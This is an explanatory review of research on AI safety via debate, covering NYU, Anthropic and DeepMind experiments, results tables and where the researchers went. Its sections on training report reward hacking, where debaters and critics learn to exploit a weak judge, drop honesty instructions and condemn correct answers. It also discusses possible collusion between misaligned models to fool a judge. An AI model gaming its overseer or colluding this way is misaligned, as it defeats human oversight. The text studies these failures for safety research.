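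Their theory explains why cooperation can beat debate when the judge is weak. When the experts keep defending opposing answers, a judge with no relevant ability can only guess, so its accuracy is about 50%. If the experts instead agree on an answer, and that answer is right more than half the time, a judge who accepts it will do better. In the experiment, the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and across the two expert pairs the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about three points worse for stronger ones.

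The judge therefore provided almost no oversight. When both experts settled on a wrong answer, it accepted that answer, and always copying the more accurate expert would have given better results than any of the procedures. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason honestly, and they say that a dishonest model would defeat disagreement resolution as well as debate. Unlike cooperation, debate includes an opponent whose job is to expose a dishonest model's lies, though it may still do worse against such a model than its supporters hope.

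### The effect of the gap and the baseline

The table gives the difference between the judge's accuracy after debate and its accuracy under each baseline, in percentage points where the researchers report numbers. The table omits Arcadia Alignment's results because they concern the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

| Study | Task | What the judge lacked | Baseline | Debate compared with baseline |
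|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after training | Stories | The text | Trained judge without arguments | +10.7 |
| Fleming | Stories | The text | No help | +42.5 |
| Fleming | Stories | The text | Consultant with an assigned answer | +17.5 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Stories, articles and science | The text | Direct answer | Higher for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues | Stories, articles and science | The text | Direct answer with the text | Lower |
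| Kenton and colleagues | Knowledge, mathematics and logic | Ability, except for the strongest judge | Direct answer | Higher for one judge, no clear difference for one, lower for two |
| Elasky and Nakasako | Code and puzzles | Ability | Consultant who chose the answer | Lower in 11 of 16 setups, higher in 1 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Puzzles | Ability | Consultant who chose the answer | +10.8 and +10.9 |
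| Elasky and colleagues | Code | Ability | Consultant who chose the answer | +0.6 to +7.6 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Mathematics | Ability | Consultant who chose the answer | +1.5 to +5.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert questions | Ability | No help | +29.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert questions | Ability | Double consultancy | −7.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert questions | Ability | Disagreement resolution | −12.9 |

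When the judge could not see the text, debate nearly always beat judging without help, because the debaters supplied facts the judge could not otherwise get. When the judge could see everything but was less capable, the result depended mostly on the baseline. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the same debates look like a large success compared with an unaided judge but a failure compared with two independent opinions. The clear gains in the study by Elasky and colleagues came from a critic that was free to agree with the proposer. Gains were less dependable when the debaters had to defend opposing answers. Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better after a debate than if they had picked one of the experts' two answers at random. When nothing was hidden from the four judges in the study by Kenton and colleagues, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than by answering directly.

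## Training language models to debate

In most of the experiments so far, researchers prompted an existing model to debate and sometimes picked the most convincing of several drafts. Irving and colleagues had instead proposed rewarding models for winning over many rounds of self-play, then keeping only the opening answer. Training can teach a model skills that a prompted debate would not show, including better rebuttals and better ways of misleading the judge, and it is hard to know in advance which it will learn faster.

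Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by selecting among drafts, which only partly imitates training. Selection can pick an argument that the model occasionally writes, but training changes the model step by step and can make it often write arguments that it would almost never have written at the start. Elasky and colleagues therefore describe their untrained debates as a test of a "narrower prerequisite": whether debate helps a weaker judge identify correct answers more accurately.

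Training also changes what researchers need to measure. Developers keep only the first answer, so the rest of the debate matters only because the judge's verdict on it becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, to find and exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Researchers therefore need to test whether an opponent can prevent it.

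### Self-play at NYU

Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023, but each debater wrote only one argument and the experiment had no consultancy baseline. At NYU, Arnesen, Rein and Michael added a second turn and several baselines in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They again used HARD questions from QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

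The debater was a version of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, that another company had extended to handle texts as long as the stories. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches from existing debates, 564 of them by people in the live NYU debates and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary examples of following instructions so that the model would not lose that ability. They trained the consultants on a similar set of consultancy speeches.

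The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers also had to train. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time, and its probabilities were badly calibrated. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies to predict the verdicts and confidence of the people who had judged them. Those people were wrong in roughly 10% of cases, but the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers then kept it fixed while training the debaters.

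For the main stage, copies of the debater argued against each other. Each debate produced several speeches that the researchers could compare:

1. The researchers designate one side as the target. In the first turn the target writes two alternative speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate.
2. In the second turn the target again writes two speeches in each version, which gives four finished transcripts.
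3. The judge states its confidence in the target's answer for each transcript. A second speech gets the confidence from its own transcript, and a first speech gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

This yields three pairs of competing speeches per debate. The researchers did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs. They then repeated the process with the improved model and trained on the combined data. The rewards did not depend on the answer key.

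Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two responses while keeping the model close to its starting point. The standard method records only which response was better. The variant also uses the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence is *r*₀ after one speech and *r*₁ after the other, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

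1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*₀ − *r*₁))),

where *γ* is 7 for debaters. A speech that leaves the judge 80% confident should thus win against one that leaves it 60% confident with a probability of about 80%. If the figures are 62% and 60%, the target is about 53%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

### Winning more and judging better

The researchers tested the model at several points in its training on 433 new questions. In a tournament between these versions, the one that had only imitated existing debates won 31% of the time, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the imitator did (p < 10⁻⁶). Khan and colleagues had also found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but they had made debaters more persuasive by selecting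 among drafts, not by rewarding models for winning during training.

Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted the imitator's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's 50% of the time, but its accuracy did not improve. Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so training helped honest and dishonest consultants equally. If the judge's accuracy was 68% throughout, the average over all versions, it would have accepted about 18% of the imitator's wrong answers and 32% of the trained consultant's, and about 54% and 68% of their correct ones.

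Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the judge was untrained and agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. They trained their own judge on examples in which the consultant was often wrong. A less gullible judge may therefore be enough to stop better consultants from lowering accuracy, at least under the mild training in their study, but accuracy did not rise as the consultants improved.

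### Two sides or a rebuttal

The live debates between people did not show whether judges benefit from the debaters' exchange or only from hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by adding stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses two consultants separately, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results. If the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing its advocate, and gives B 60% (so A 40%) after hearing the other, the average for A is 60%. Averaging corrects for a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. In double consultancy, the judge sees both cases and can compare them directly. These two baselines and ordinary consultancy all use the same consultants, which were trained to win without an opponent.

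The table gives the judge's accuracy across all versions of the models. "Easy" questions are the 66% on which the imitator picked the correct answer when free to choose which one to defend.

| | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

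Debate beat single consultancy by nine points overall. Four of these came from hearing an advocate for each answer, three from reading the two cases side by side, and only two from anything specific to debate. Any procedure that let the judge hear both sides would therefore have produced much of the gain over consultancy that earlier studies credited to debate.

The nine-point advantage is the same on easy and hard questions, but debate and double consultancy differ by 0.3 points on easy questions and by 3.7, about two fifths of the total, on hard ones. One would hope an opponent helps on hard questions, but Arnesen and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The division into easy and hard is also rough, because a model that chooses between two answers will often pick the right one by luck. The researchers draw the more limited conclusion that the benefit of stronger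 debaters isn't confined to questions the debater could already answer, since judgments became more accurate on both easy and hard questions.

The remaining advantage probably doesn't come from rebuttal. When the researchers trained separate models to debate for a single turn, in which neither side could respond to the other, judges were as accurate as they were after two turns. Khan and colleagues and DeepMind's 2024 study also found that extra rounds did not help. The second speeches often look like rebuttals, where one debater accuses the other of misreading a quote, but they seem to have had little influence on the verdict.

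An opponent may still help by changing what a model learns. During training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotes in their second speeches were repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so a debater gains less from making it. They also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been a judge in training. Debaters' success with GPT-4o correlated almost perfectly with their success with the training judge (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, because they had partly learned what convinced the training judge in particular.

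The judge had an easier task than it would in the setting the proposal is meant for. It was a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ when debaters have an advantage in reasoning ability, and that stronger debaters might discover obfuscated arguments. The training was also light, with two rounds of a method designed to keep the model near its starting point. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for winning need not make it less informative, but it did not test what happens when a model has both the ability and the incentive to exploit its judge.

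### Reward hacking with a weaker judge

DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested the judge harder. It started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human raters used in RLHF. RLAIF is prone to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit systematic errors in the reward, so its scores rise while its work stays the same or gets worse. The risk is greatest when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises.

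The researchers chose mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. Software can check the final answers to these problems, but the researchers used the answers only to measure results. One model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which responded to it. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

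The judge decided eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct. If it sided with the proposer six times, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with two other training methods. In the baseline, the same judge assessed solutions from a proposer that worked without a critic. In the other, software checked the answers against the key, and the results of this training give an approximate upper limit on what a judge-based method could achieve.

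To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge could still tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* and *FP* count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* count the wrong and correct ones that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

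Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. Later in training, the proposer still solves 70 problems, but the judge now accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions has risen from 75% to 93%, so the reward looks much better, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as this kind of decline.

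### What the opponent changed

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell as the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same happened in every setup where a single model trained against the judge. With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy rose to a peak and stayed near it.

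| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, or two percentage points. The researchers consider the stability more important, because someone training without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and training should stop. The 72.6% for the judge alone is its peak accuracy, which could be identified only with the answer key.

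The evidence that debate reaches a higher peak is weaker than the paper's 99.87% probability suggests. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident. It also combines three baseline runs with four debate runs that had different limits on the critic or different instructions. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning. Slower learning alone is a harder explanation to accept for the judge's different outcomes, since the proposer trained with a critic had also stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training and did not then begin to decline.

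In a second experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, to make it more like someone who can't solve the problem at all. This weaker judge did better with a critique than without one. It did better still when the proposer could reply to the critique, which had not helped the ordinary judge. With the reply, the weaker judge's coefficient fell at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's had with a critique alone, though from a lower starting point, and the proposer reached nearly the same accuracy.

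This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a further turn can help, and it suggests why so many others found no benefit. A judge that can work out the answer alone may not need the exchange. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was stronger than its debaters, and many judges in other studies were nearly as strong as their debaters. But the result comes from one task, and it depended on both players trying heavily to sway the weaker judge, which was not what the researchers had hoped for.

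### Instructions that do not survive training

Kenton and colleagues' experiment also shows how rewards affect a critic that is free to agree, like the one in the study by Elasky and colleagues. They instructed one critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, and another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both ended up behaving the same way. The critic that was free to agree often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. A protocol that depends on an honest critic therefore has to reward honesty, because instructing the critic to be honest isn't enough.

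The same pressure helped when the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training against the judge, with or without a critic, overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without the instruction. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that learned to deceive through its own training may not stop as readily as one that was only instructed to.

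Several alternatives to debate worked no better than the plain baseline. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the proposer lay out numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary trials, debates that allowed a draw did no better than the baseline, which is discouraging for Bowman's idea that a debate should be able to end undecided. A critic that did not train alongside the proposer also did no better than the baseline. In contrast, when Arcadia Alignment simulated training by selecting drafts, it found that an optimized critic was no more useful than an ordinary one. The two results may be compatible if a fixed critic is adequate at first but becomes inadequate as the proposer learns to get around it. Selecting drafts is unlikely to reveal this, because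 it never changes the proposer.

Learning to exploit the judge also seems to generalize better than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key overfitted badly, improving much more on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for training against the judge. The researchers think this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill depends more on the question. If so, training on a few tasks with an exploitable judge could affect a model's behavior on many others.

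### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

The critic can also hack the judge by getting it to reject correct solutions. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. They believe debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

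A subtle error may take more than the 150-word limit to explain. Even with the limit, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the trained critic pointed out real mistakes but mixed them with superficial attempts to sway the judge, which "does not necessarily inspire confidence". They are less troubled by the critic's dishonesty as such. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate. Because the critic sees the solution before it responds, the proposer has to write something that withstands any objection, so the protocol is conservative and errs towards rejecting good answers.

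Wells and colleagues ran a parallel study, which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debaters worked on the harder problems in MATH, an older set of competition questions. As at DeepMind, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it, in either two or four turns. The researchers compared the results with those from consultancy and from training on the answer key.

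The proposer's accuracy rose under every method. Under the weak judge, both forms of debate did better than consultancy but worse than the answer key, as the researchers had expected. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods gave nearly the same results. But in the four-turn debates, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to condemn solutions regardless of their quality and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

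The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because reinforcement learning rewards an attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If, hypothetically, the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions would still earn more reward on average. But the reward would have lost most of its information about correctness, and it would lose the rest if the critic learned to defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often.

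Kenton and colleagues say a key difference from their own study is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well, so there was little for training to improve. They suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it artificially. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained had room to improve as both a proposer and a critic. The word limit on DeepMind's critic may also have mattered, since the researchers chose it to prevent the critic from dominating. The positive result therefore depends partly on a safeguard that the researchers found by trial and error, with answers available to show that it worked.

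The comparison by Wells and colleagues is also tentative, because it rests on one random seed and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy. They present it as a sign that the approach can work. Carro and colleagues, summarizing both studies, call debate a promising training protocol but consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

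Improving the critic directly is difficult, more because of the judge than the critic. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic separately, using the true answers as its reward. It became good at saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been reluctant to change its mind. Similarly, DeepMind had earlier found that judges often ignored an honest debater who had identified the flaw.

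Changing the debate protocol to fit the theory has not solved the problem either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover–estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou used reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers, and took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions. They still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. This is compatible with the theory, which does not show that training will find the strategies the theory relies on.

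The 2026 studies also share a limitation. They all use tasks with checkable answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the judge had been fooled. But developers could train directly on those answers, without debate. They would need debate for tasks such as open-ended research or long pieces of work by AI agents, which often have no single correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder on such tasks to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Even in mathematics, their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flaw in the reasoning did not prove it wrong. The judge might still have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues mention the possibility of training with small models and having a much stronger model, kept out of training, check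 the results.

Finally, debate training assumes that the players want to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. Their approach starts with models that do not collude and relies on the competitive reward to prevent collusion from developing.

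## Where the researchers and the program went

By 2026, when Google DeepMind trained debaters against a weak judge, most of the people who had led the NYU experiments had stopped working at NYU. Bowman and Ethan Perez had gone to Anthropic, which ran its own debate project in 2023. Others had gone to Google, Meta and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Personal pages, job advertisements and acknowledgements record these moves, but many are undated and few include reasons.

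### Bowman's two positions

In April 2022, Bowman presented the first negative result on debate as the work of his group at NYU, and he planned to continue with multi-turn debates. In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, a job advertisement that cites this result, he announced plans for a research center modeled on CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The first funding came from Open Philanthropy, for a project inspired by the debate proposal. He warned applicants that he would have less time for them in the coming year because he would also hold a visiting position at Anthropic.

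The planned center became the NYU Alignment Research Group. In the founding post on the group's NYU site, Bowman wrote that university labs are mostly labels for groups of people, and that about a dozen researchers had signed on. He worried that while training a simple model with RLHF to be truthful might teach it to try to tell the truth, the same training might teach a model that understood its own situation to tell its developers whatever they already believed. His list of first projects began with debate and related methods in which a model helps people evaluate difficult work, followed by sandwiching experiments. He considered these methods some of the best-vetted strategies for alignment, although researchers had done little to test them.

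Bowman's leave from NYU began in the summer of 2022. According to The Org's profile *Sam Bowman*, he started at Anthropic that June. In November, he and his colleagues published the sandwiching experiment as an Anthropic paper, with Bowman and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as the contacts. Bowman later wrote on his NYU page that he would spend most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic until at least 2025. He still advised research at NYU but took no new students. On a more recent page, he calls the leave long-term and writes that he led the Alignment Research Group "during 2022-24".

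However, NYU announced on July 30, 2026, that the group had joined an alliance of outside researchers organized by Microsoft's AI Red Team, with a gift of $25,000, and named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders (NYU, 2026). Bowman still holds his NYU title, which may be why the university lists him. The group has continued since his daily involvement ended. NYU described the group's current subject as the longer-term consequences of deploying highly capable systems and did not mention debate.

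Jobs in the NYU Alignment Research Group were temporary. In its *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, Bowman offered a one-year renewable contract, starting in 2023, to someone who would lead projects on scalable oversight. People on such contracts, like PhD students, usually leave after a few years, so the group would probably have lost many of its members regardless of what its experiments found.

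### Who joined Anthropic and who did not

In *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, Perez introduced himself as a final-year PhD student at NYU who wanted to hire interns for early 2022. The April 2022 debate study by Parrish and colleagues still listed his affiliation as NYU. He became a research scientist at Anthropic that year, according to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, and he was one of Anthropic's authors on the sandwiching paper in November. His doctoral supervisors were Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, not Bowman, but he wrote in a speaker biography for Underline, a platform for conference talks, that he still spent some time at NYU working with Bowman's group.

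| Person | Part in the work | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | Led the NYU group and the sandwiching experiment | Anthropic, on leave from NYU |
| Ethan Perez | Coauthor of the first NYU debate study, the sandwiching experiment and the study by Khan and colleagues | Anthropic |
| Akbir Khan | Led the 2024 study of model debaters, as a PhD student at University College London | Anthropic |
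| Alicia Parrish | Led the two negative studies of 2022 | Google |
| Richard Pang | Led the construction of QuALITY | Meta |
| Julian Michael | Led the live debates and worked on self-play | Scale AI, then Meta |
| David Rein | Built GPQA and worked on the live debates and self-play | METR |
| Samuel Arnesen | Led the self-play study | Still at NYU on his own page |
| Salsabila Mahdi | Worked on the live debates | Unclear |

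Only Bowman and Perez clearly went from the NYU debate experiments to Anthropic. Khan came from London, where his advisers, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, were also his coauthors. MATS is a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, and its profile *Akbir Khan* describes him as interested in scalable oversight techniques, which he treats mainly as a problem of several agents learning together. His debate paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

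Parrish, whose studies had given the discouraging results, started working at Google in September 2022, according to The Org's profile *Alicia Parrish*. The second of those studies, on two-turn debate, appeared a month later. According to Google Research's *Alicia Vail Parrish*, she uses tools from linguistics and psychology to study how to collect good language data. Her later publications concern health-related biases in language models and differences in how people rate the safety of chatbot conversations. They continue the careful collection of human judgments she did at NYU, but don't involve debate.

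Pang moved to Meta, according to *PhD students*, a list of former students and collaborators kept by the NYU professor He He. The list also includes Shi Feng, who was a postdoctoral researcher under her and Bowman and now teaches at George Washington University.

According to his homepage, Michael works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta, and previously headed the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab at the data company Scale AI. He still lists debate, as a way to train and evaluate models, among his special interests.

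Rein was an early employee of the AI company Cohere before doing research at NYU with Bowman. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) introduces him as a researcher at METR and a coauthor of its work on how long a task AI systems can complete. After leaving OpenAI, Barnes worked with Christiano to found the organization that became METR. The publication database dblp lists a 2025 paper by her, Rein and two others on how AI affects experienced programmers' productivity. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein said his doubts about existing evaluations came mainly from thinking about scalable oversight.

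GPQA has taken a similar path. In his 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman explained why debate research needed a harder test than QuALITY. Debates on QuALITY have to be short, since a long one can end up quoting the whole story, and judges have to stay off the internet, where many of the stories are available. GPQA was meant to remove both restrictions, because its questions are hard to answer with a web search. Bowman expected to run full debates on it once models were good enough to argue about its questions. Developers instead adopted it as a test of model capabilities, and models then became so accurate on it that an overseer could add little.

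Arnesen, who trained models to win debates, describes himself on his page as a research engineer in the NYU group and a former Amazon programmer. He was also a runner-up at the World Universities Debating Championship. The evidence on Mahdi doesn't go beyond the 2023 work. Anthropic thanked Mahdi in its debate update that year, but it thanked people from several institutions, so the acknowledgment isn't evidence of a later job.

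### The 2023 agenda

In 2023, Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote up their plan for human-moderated debate between AI systems. They wanted to get correct answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. In his talk, Bowman gave the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. A model that had read more than any chemist might propose good candidates, but a tentative answer that nobody could check would be little use. He wanted to be able to trust every answer the method gave, even if it left many questions unanswered.

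He also wanted this because many of the worst scenarios with deceptive AI involve a model convincing people of something false, and a reliable way to find the truth would make such deception harder. He thought it would also help with sycophancy, because trainers could find out how a model understands a situation before rating its behavior.

In this plan, a human judge receives feedback on many questions with known answers. The debaters are more knowledgeable or more skilled than the judge, and their rewards depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the other gets a small penalty. Debaters are supposed to back up factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the judge can run. Bowman said that without such evidence, training debaters to win could teach them to make things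 up.

The judge should also refuse to choose a side unless that side has made a complete case. If debater A has answered every objection and argued more clearly than B, but has left one of the judge's questions open, the judge should still say 50-50. Bowman saw this rule and the presence of an opponent as partly redundant safeguards against false answers. He wanted an opponent because he did not want to depend on a judge reasoning infallibly when checking an argument alone.

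In his slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman named four sources for the plan: the original proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, Irving and Askell's paper on human judges, Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments, and a proposal by Evan Hubinger called AI safety via market making. In Hubinger's version, a single debater repeatedly looks for the argument that would most change the judge's mind, until no argument changes it. Bowman called his agenda a fork of this longer line of work and said it owed the earlier ideas a big debt.

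The fork drops the original goal of settling questions whose full argument is too long for anyone to read. The judge has to see a complete argument, and Bowman expected a successful case to be close to a proof. In the complexity analogy, this is nearer to NP than to PSPACE. He acknowledged that the method fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. If such questions turned out to be central to safety, researchers would have to return to the original idea and solve its theoretical problems.

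The audience raised three objections. One person asked why the plan did not imitate peer review, in which an author defends a sincere claim and a reviewer criticizes it without having to argue for the opposite. Bowman answered that peer review works because we can usually assume people believe what they defend. He did not want to assume this of models, and thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was the better comparison. Experiments in 2026 gave some support to both positions. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic free to agree helps a weak judge, while DeepMind's critic stopped agreeing once training rewarded it for winning.

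Another questioner described two debaters who are confidently wrong because neither has the right theory. The first makes a plausible argument and the second finds nothing to say against it. Bowman replied that the judge must notice the gap by checking the evidence and the logic, instead of just deciding who did better. He admitted that this would make debates very long and expensive. It also depends heavily on the judge's diligence. The NYU judges, who had practiced for months, still stopped too early in some debates, and model judges often ignored a flaw that an honest debater had pointed out.

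The third objection was that training would teach debaters to hide their errors where human judges have blind spots. Bowman thought a careful judge would eventually learn to avoid any fallacy that someone pointed out often enough. He also intended debate as a last resort for a small group of heavily trained judges, not as a product for ordinary users. The judges would use it to verify safety or to check other methods of getting truthful answers. If people had deep flaws in their reasoning that no training could remove, he said, "none of this works", and he suspected that science and democracy would be in trouble too.

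The plan's largest assumption is that judges who practice on questions people can answer will also judge well on much harder, less familiar ones. Anthropic proposed a test of this in its 2023 update. Researchers would first train the debater and the judge together on tasks with known answers. They would then freeze the judge, train the debater further through self-play on a new kind of task, and see whether the judge's decisions on that task became accurate. They would use the new task's answers only for scoring, as in sandwiching. The self-play experiments at NYU and the training study at DeepMind each used only one kind of task, so they did not test this assumption.

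### How the two groups overlapped

Anthropic thanked 28 people in its 2023 update for help, feedback or discussion. They included Michael, Rein, Mahdi and Arnesen from the NYU group, as well as Irving, Khan and five of Khan's coauthors, among them Bowman and Perez. In his slides, Bowman presented the live debates, the Claude 2 experiments and GPQA as parts of one agenda, with a single list of contributors. He listed funding separately for the NYU projects, which had money from Schmidt Futures, the National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple and Open Philanthropy, among others.

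NYU and Anthropic researchers drew on each other's work. Anthropic used QuALITY, an NYU dataset, as the test for its sandwiching experiment and its debate training. Khan and colleagues, who included Radhakrishnan, Bowman and Perez, selected persuasive arguments with the same placeholder replies that Radhakrishnan had used at Anthropic, and took their consultancy baseline from the NYU debates. Arnesen then trained his debaters and his judge on transcripts from both the NYU debates and Khan's study.

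The evidence that Anthropic worked on debate because Bowman and Perez went there is weak. People at the company were already interested in the idea. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote the original debate proposal, and Amanda Askell had written with Irving about the need for experiments on human judges. Both also co-wrote the 2022 sandwiching paper. Radhakrishnan mentions earlier, failed attempts at debate inside Anthropic, but does not say when they took place or who made them. At NYU, Bowman's group had planned debates of several turns before he left, and might have run them anyway.

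Labs can also use published methods without involving the people who developed them. Google DeepMind used QuALITY and the consultancy baseline in its 2024 comparison, and none of the NYU experimenters were among its authors. Some of the same people did study the same questions with the same dataset and protocols at both NYU and Anthropic. But to tell whether the moves caused the later work, we would need to know what Anthropic had planned before 2022, or what the researchers who stayed at NYU would have done if Bowman had been there full-time.

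### Anthropic after 2023

In the 2023 update, Radhakrishnan proposed four next steps: more tasks, better sandwiching tests, experiments with human judges, and a test of whether debate still works when models try to subvert it. Khan and colleagues ran large-scale experiments with human judges in 2024. Their study involved University College London and MATS as well as Anthropic, so it does not show that debate was a large project inside Anthropic.

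The stated research interests of the two senior researchers from NYU have since shifted. MATS's profile *Sam Bowman* describes his group at Anthropic as working on alignment and welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern), with a particular focus on evaluation. It lists his topics as control, model organisms, red-teaming, and scheming and deception. Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its overseers, and model organisms are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw so they can study it. MATS's profile *Ethan Perez* describes him as leading a team on control and adversarial robustness, and mentions debate among the projects he previously led. Perez's own forum profile also describes his tests of debate as past work.

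The 2025 papers in the bibliography *Ethan Perez* fit this description. They include *Agentic Misalignment*, on models as insider threats, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Another, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is closer to the old question of how to get good answers from a model when people cannot supply them, but its approach is to train without human labels instead of improving human judgment.

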